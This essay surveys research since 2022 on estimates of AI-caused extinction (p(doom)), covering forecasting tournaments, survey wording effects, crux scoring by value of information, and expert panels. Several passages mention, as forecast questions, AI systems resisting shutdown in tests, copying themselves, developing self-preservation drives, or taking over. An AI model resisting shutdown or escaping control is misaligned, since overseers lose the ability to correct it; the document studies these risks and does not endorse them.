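People who want to split p(doom) into parts expect the parts to get different answers, and many hope that discussing them will help people agree. Research since 2022 suggests that wording, dates and conditions change the answers, in one experiment by a factor of about a million. Researchers have found much less evidence that splitting up the question helps people agree.

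### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast dozens of events, argued about them in online teams, and could earn money by persuading others.

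According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. These were the median estimates for extinction caused by AI, with those of a sample of the public for comparison:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
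|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The estimates depend heavily on the horizon. The experts' figure for 2100 is 150 times their figure for 2030, and the superforecasters' is 3,800 times theirs. Between the 2030 and 2100 estimates, the ratio of the experts' figure to the superforecasters' falls from 200 to about 8, but the difference grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. For most decisions, the difference in percentage points matters more than the ratio.

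People also disagreed within each group. Among the 88 superforecasters who gave an estimate for 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Much of that spread has no practical importance, since few governments would treat one in a billion differently from one in a trillion. But some superforecasters gave estimates far above the group's median of 0.38%.

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, despite the prizes. Some participants blamed the format, in which they read one another's hurried notes and sometimes waited a week for a reply. One participant found it frustrating to argue about even a well-defined p(doom), but learned from the arguments that people mainly disagreed about whether AI would transform the world this century.

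The experts weren't typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks unusually seriously. One reader of the results noted that about half the experts had dropped out, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

### Odds, percentages and other wordings

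The institute also tested the question's format on members of the public. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, giving a median below 1 in 10 million.

This experiment had people answer in odds and also changed the examples they saw, so it can't show how much each change contributed to the drop. A reader suggested varying the examples separately. For instance, people answering in percentages could be told that a newborn has a 0.00001% chance of becoming US president, while people answering in odds could be shown mostly common events, such as a die landing on five.

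Experts' estimates may also depend on the format of the question. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who mostly had settled views already, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

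AI researchers' answers also changed with the wording, though far less. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, nearly everyone answered some question that mentioned extinction, and the version each person saw was chosen at random. Any large difference between versions is therefore probably due to the wording rather than to who answered.

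| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

The last result is odd because the median for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. The first is only one way the second could happen, so it can't be more likely. Perhaps naming a cause helps people imagine the disaster. If so, splitting a risk into vivid parts can raise the total estimate, just as splitting a path to disaster into many steps can lower it.

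The time limit hardly changed the answers. Respondents may have reasonably thought that nearly all the danger lies in this century, or they may have paid little attention to the date. Since each person saw only one version, the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

The table also shows how much depends on the choice of average. A journalist could report the same answers to the first question as 5% or as 16%. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a question about human extinction from any cause by 2100 had a median of 1% and a mean of 8% in July 2019. (Since nobody can collect on a correct forecast of extinction, forecasters have a reason to go low.)

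Polls of the public vary even more, so any one figure deserves little weight. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier research in which Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, compared with 2% from the tournament's public sample for the same event and date. When pollsters offered words instead of numbers in 2023, 46% of respondents said extinction by AI within 50 years was "not at all likely."

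### Eight weeks of argument

In spring 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks both groups read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

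They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people living in a rich world would not count.

The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to the worried group's drop. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three had become more hopeful about how people would respond, and a p(doom) reported on its own hides that kind of change.

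Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The participants defined powerful AI as AI that beats people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Both groups thought AI this capable was very likely by 2100, so disagreement about whether it is coming doesn't explain the gap either.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
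|---|---|---|
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The last row includes outcomes short of extinction, such as the death of half the population or a collapse in people's wellbeing. On that question the worried group's estimate was only a third higher than the sceptics', while on existential catastrophe by 2100 it was more than 160 times as high. Rosenberg and colleagues changed both the horizon and the list of outcomes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to narrowing the gap. The groups' dates for humans losing their central role were 405 years apart, which suggests that the change in horizon explains much of the narrowing.

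That is the best evidence in these studies that asking a different question can reveal agreement. The broader question showed that the participants already agreed about more than their numbers for 2100 suggested, though their views didn't converge.

One commenter on the study thought extinction was about one-fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI, and so found the focus on extinction misleading. Christiano similarly separates takeover from mass death. Someone with that view could look like a sceptic when asked about extinction but belong to the worried group when asked about extremely bad outcomes.

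The remaining disagreement was partly about how to reason. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group reasoned from what had happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. Stating p(doom) more carefully seems unlikely to help either side settle this.

Differences between probability estimates may matter less for policy than they appear to. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Others called their own low estimates worrying.

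### Scoring questions by how much they would inform a forecast

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds and would ideally be known by 2030. The researchers scored each crux by its value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer.

Information theory provides a way to calculate this. A person's uncertainty about an event they think has probability p is

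H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If q is the chance that the answer to a crux is yes, and the person would then move to p₁, or to p₀ if the answer is no, the value of the question is

H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)].

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scores with a worried participant who puts the risk at 25%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower that estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Learning whether the event happens would reduce the participant's uncertainty from 0.811 bits to an average of 0.769 bits. This reduction of 0.042 bits is about 5% of what an oracle would provide by revealing whether the catastrophe will happen. In their matching example, a sceptic at 1% would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, and the question would provide about 9% of the information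 the oracle would.

At least half the participants in each group had a question that scored in roughly that range. The scores may look low because the standard is demanding. It compares learning the answer to a question that can be resolved by 2030 with learning for certain whether humans will go extinct.

In 2024, McCaslin and colleagues studied conditional trees, which are branching sets of forecasts where each branch gives the probability of later events if an earlier one happens. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change their view of the risk, and turned these into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of extinction by AI given each answer. The questions for 2030 scored on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

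The panel had only eight people. The score also measures how much forecasters expect to change their estimates, and they could be wrong about that or change them in the wrong direction. Still, people can use the score to decide which events to track and which to ignore, which they can't do with a p(doom).

The answer to a question can change two people's estimates of AI risk without being expected to narrow their disagreement. Suppose Ida puts the risk at 24% and Jon at 2%, a gap of 22 points, and both see a 50% chance that AI systems will resist being shut down in tests by 2030. If that happened, Ida would move to 32% and Jon to 3.5%, a gap of 28.5 points. If it didn't, Ida would move to 16% and Jon to 0.5%, a gap of 15.5 points. Since both consider the two outcomes equally likely, the gap they should expect is the average, which is still 22 points.

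Now suppose Ida thinks the event is 80% likely and Jon thinks it is 10% likely. If it happened, Ida would move to 28% and Jon to 11%, and the gap between them would shrink to 17 points. If it didn't, they would move to 8% and 1%, and the gap would shrink to 7 points. Two people can expect the outcome of an event to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

This may explain why the search for cruxes had so little success. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. If they expect much the same things by 2030, the events of the next few years won't show which side was right. One of the best cruxes in the 2024 study was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg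 and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce a typical gap of 22.7 points to about 21.5.

The two groups also found different questions most informative. The worried participants mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power. Both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds.

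### Familiarity and who chooses to answer

Another possible explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, out of 1,090 who were emailed. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with various technical ideas.

Field found two clusters of belief. Some people saw AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, and they tended to think the risks were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they tended to want more caution. The first group knew less about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract puts the share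 who had heard of it at 21%, which doesn't fit that figure.)

Field recommends that people who want to communicate about AI safety begin with the basic concepts, but reading more would not necessarily make sceptics worry more. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and the sceptics in the 2024 study barely changed their estimates despite having 80 hours to learn the arguments.

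Field asked respondents whether they agreed with statements about AI risk, rather than asking for probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that the public estimates are too high and that the danger is still worth working on, but that combination of views might not be visible in a p(doom).

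The people who answer such surveys may not be representative of their profession. In Field's survey, only about a tenth of those contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. At a February 2026 meeting of people who work on existential risk, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 25%, but people who choose that career can be expected to give high estimates.

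In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, conditional on "unimpeded" AI development. The AI researchers who gave a median of 5% in 2023 had no such condition. But the Harvard audience had also chosen to attend, had just heard the case for alarm, and answered more than two years later than the researchers, so the 65-point difference shouldn't be attributed to that condition alone.

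### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

The institute's newest project avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, along with 60 superforecasters. For comparison, 1,400 members of the public also answer. Narayanan is a co-author. He rejects extinction forecasts as a basis for policy, but most of the panel's questions are about progress and adoption.

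Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts contributed about equally to the variation in forecasts. So a range covering all the experts' best guesses would still understate how unsure they are.

Between May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Panellists gave one set of estimates for a world where AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and another for a world where it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

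| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates depend heavily on both the condition and the time horizon. Someone who left these out could quote any number from 0.08% to 10% as "the experts' estimate". The condition concerns the technology rather than a policy, so a government that slowed AI down wouldn't necessarily achieve the fivefold difference for 2100.

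Panellists' reasons suggest that the speed of AI progress itself matters. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

The Forecasting Research Institute published no overall estimate for this catastrophe. To work one out, readers would also need the risk under moderate progress and the chance of each speed. An earlier survey doesn't supply those chances, because it asked experts to predict how panellists would vote. The average expert predicted that in 2030, 23% of panellists would say the world most closely matched the rapid scenario and 28% would say it matched the slow one. The institute at first described these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios, but corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP* after a reader pointed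 out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. The two can differ greatly, since someone who is 99% sure that the rapid scenario will come third could still predict that it will get 23% of the vote.

Which group seems more worried depends on the outcome being forecast. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. In 2022, superforecasters had been the least worried about extinction by AI. The participants weren't all the same, but someone can consistently think that AI will probably cause serious accidents and almost certainly won't kill everyone.

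*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers harms of an intermediate size. It reports on 272 experts who assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments added no new measures against AI risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that catastrophic harm could be a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or something less tangible such as the collapse of democratic norms.

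The institute's panel seems less worried. Its experts gave a one-in-four chance that the first major harm event, if there is one, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62% chance of such an event gives roughly 16% for one by then, even though 50 deaths would be enough to qualify. The business-as-usual condition and the intangible harms could each explain part of the difference. The studies also used different experts, and one reports means while the other reports medians. With so many differences, comparing the two results can't isolate the condition's effect.

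### Why a good record may not carry over to extinction

If experts say 3% and superforecasters say 0.38%, it would help to know which group predicts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that could be checked by mid-2025.

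On AI they had both been too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three tests:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
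| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters' errors in predicting the three test scores are a reason to trust their low estimates of AI risk slightly less, particularly if those estimates relied on slow progress. The evidence is weak, because the same improvements in language models raised all three scores, so the forecasters made something closer to one mistake than three. A person could also predict every score correctly without knowing whether AI systems will want to harm people or whether anyone could stop them.

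Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on political and economic questions that were resolved within about two years. Forecasters who expect little change are often right on such questions. Suppose there are a hundred questions about whether a government will fall or a war will start this year, and the answer to three of them turns out to be yes. A forecaster who says 3% every time will be perfectly calibrated without understanding any of the countries involved. The same habit of expecting little change would produce a low estimate for extinction by AI whether or not the danger was real.

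Forecasters also improve by finding out when they were wrong, which nobody can do with extinction. The tournament's organisers tried to work around this by rewarding participants for predicting what others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe from every source. But predicting other people's answers is a different skill from predicting events, and a group can share the same mistake.

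The experts' knowledge of how AI systems work may help them predict the next few years, but it gives them no practice at predicting human extinction either. The most worried participants also made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong. This may be because they expect the danger to come later, or because people are less careful when nobody will check their forecasts.

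One reader noted that several of the top forecasters in Scott Alexander's 2023 contest give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that agreeing with these forecasters might have made the pattern easier to notice. Many of the questions from the 2024 study will have answers in 2030, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a group's forecasts about 2100 if it predicts 2030 well.

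### Testing conditional against unconditional estimates

None of these studies has tested whether people do better by stating a p(doom) or by stating the risk under named policies. The panel's 2026 survey came close because the same experts considered two conditions, but these were speeds of progress, not policies, and the institute gave no unconditional estimate for comparison. The workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute considered policies in four scenarios set in 2030, but only five or six people forecast each question on average, and the organisers warned that the results might easily change.

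A proper test would check whether each person's estimate of the total risk matched the average of their estimates under two policies, weighted by the chance they gave each policy. Researchers would ask for all of these estimates, using the same event and date throughout. Half the participants would give the total first and half would give it last, with some days in between, so that they couldn't just calculate one answer from the others. Researchers would also need to ask each person separately what effect imposing each policy would have.

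Repeating the questions a month later would show which answers are stable. If people's conditional estimates vary more than their overall estimates, the extra detail may be mostly noise.

Splitting up their p(doom)s made Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee look further apart, but it also showed which of them had reason to support a slowdown. It would therefore be a mistake to judge the result by how much people agree.

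A better measure is what other people learn from the estimates. Researchers could show some readers only each forecaster's total probability of doom and show others the conditional estimates as well, then ask both groups to predict which policies each forecaster supports. If the second group did no better, that would seriously weaken the case for conditional estimates.

Testing the accuracy of risk forecasts would require forecasts of smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already forecasts whether AI will cause a major harm event, and it gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel could also estimate the chance of a harm event between 2031 and 2035 with such a restriction and without one. Only one of these two estimates could be checked, because the restriction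 will either happen or not, so the panel would need to make many such pairs. In 2025 a reader suggested that the panel forecast the effects of specific interventions, and the institute replied that it tends to study risk in separate projects but would include some risk questions in later surveys.
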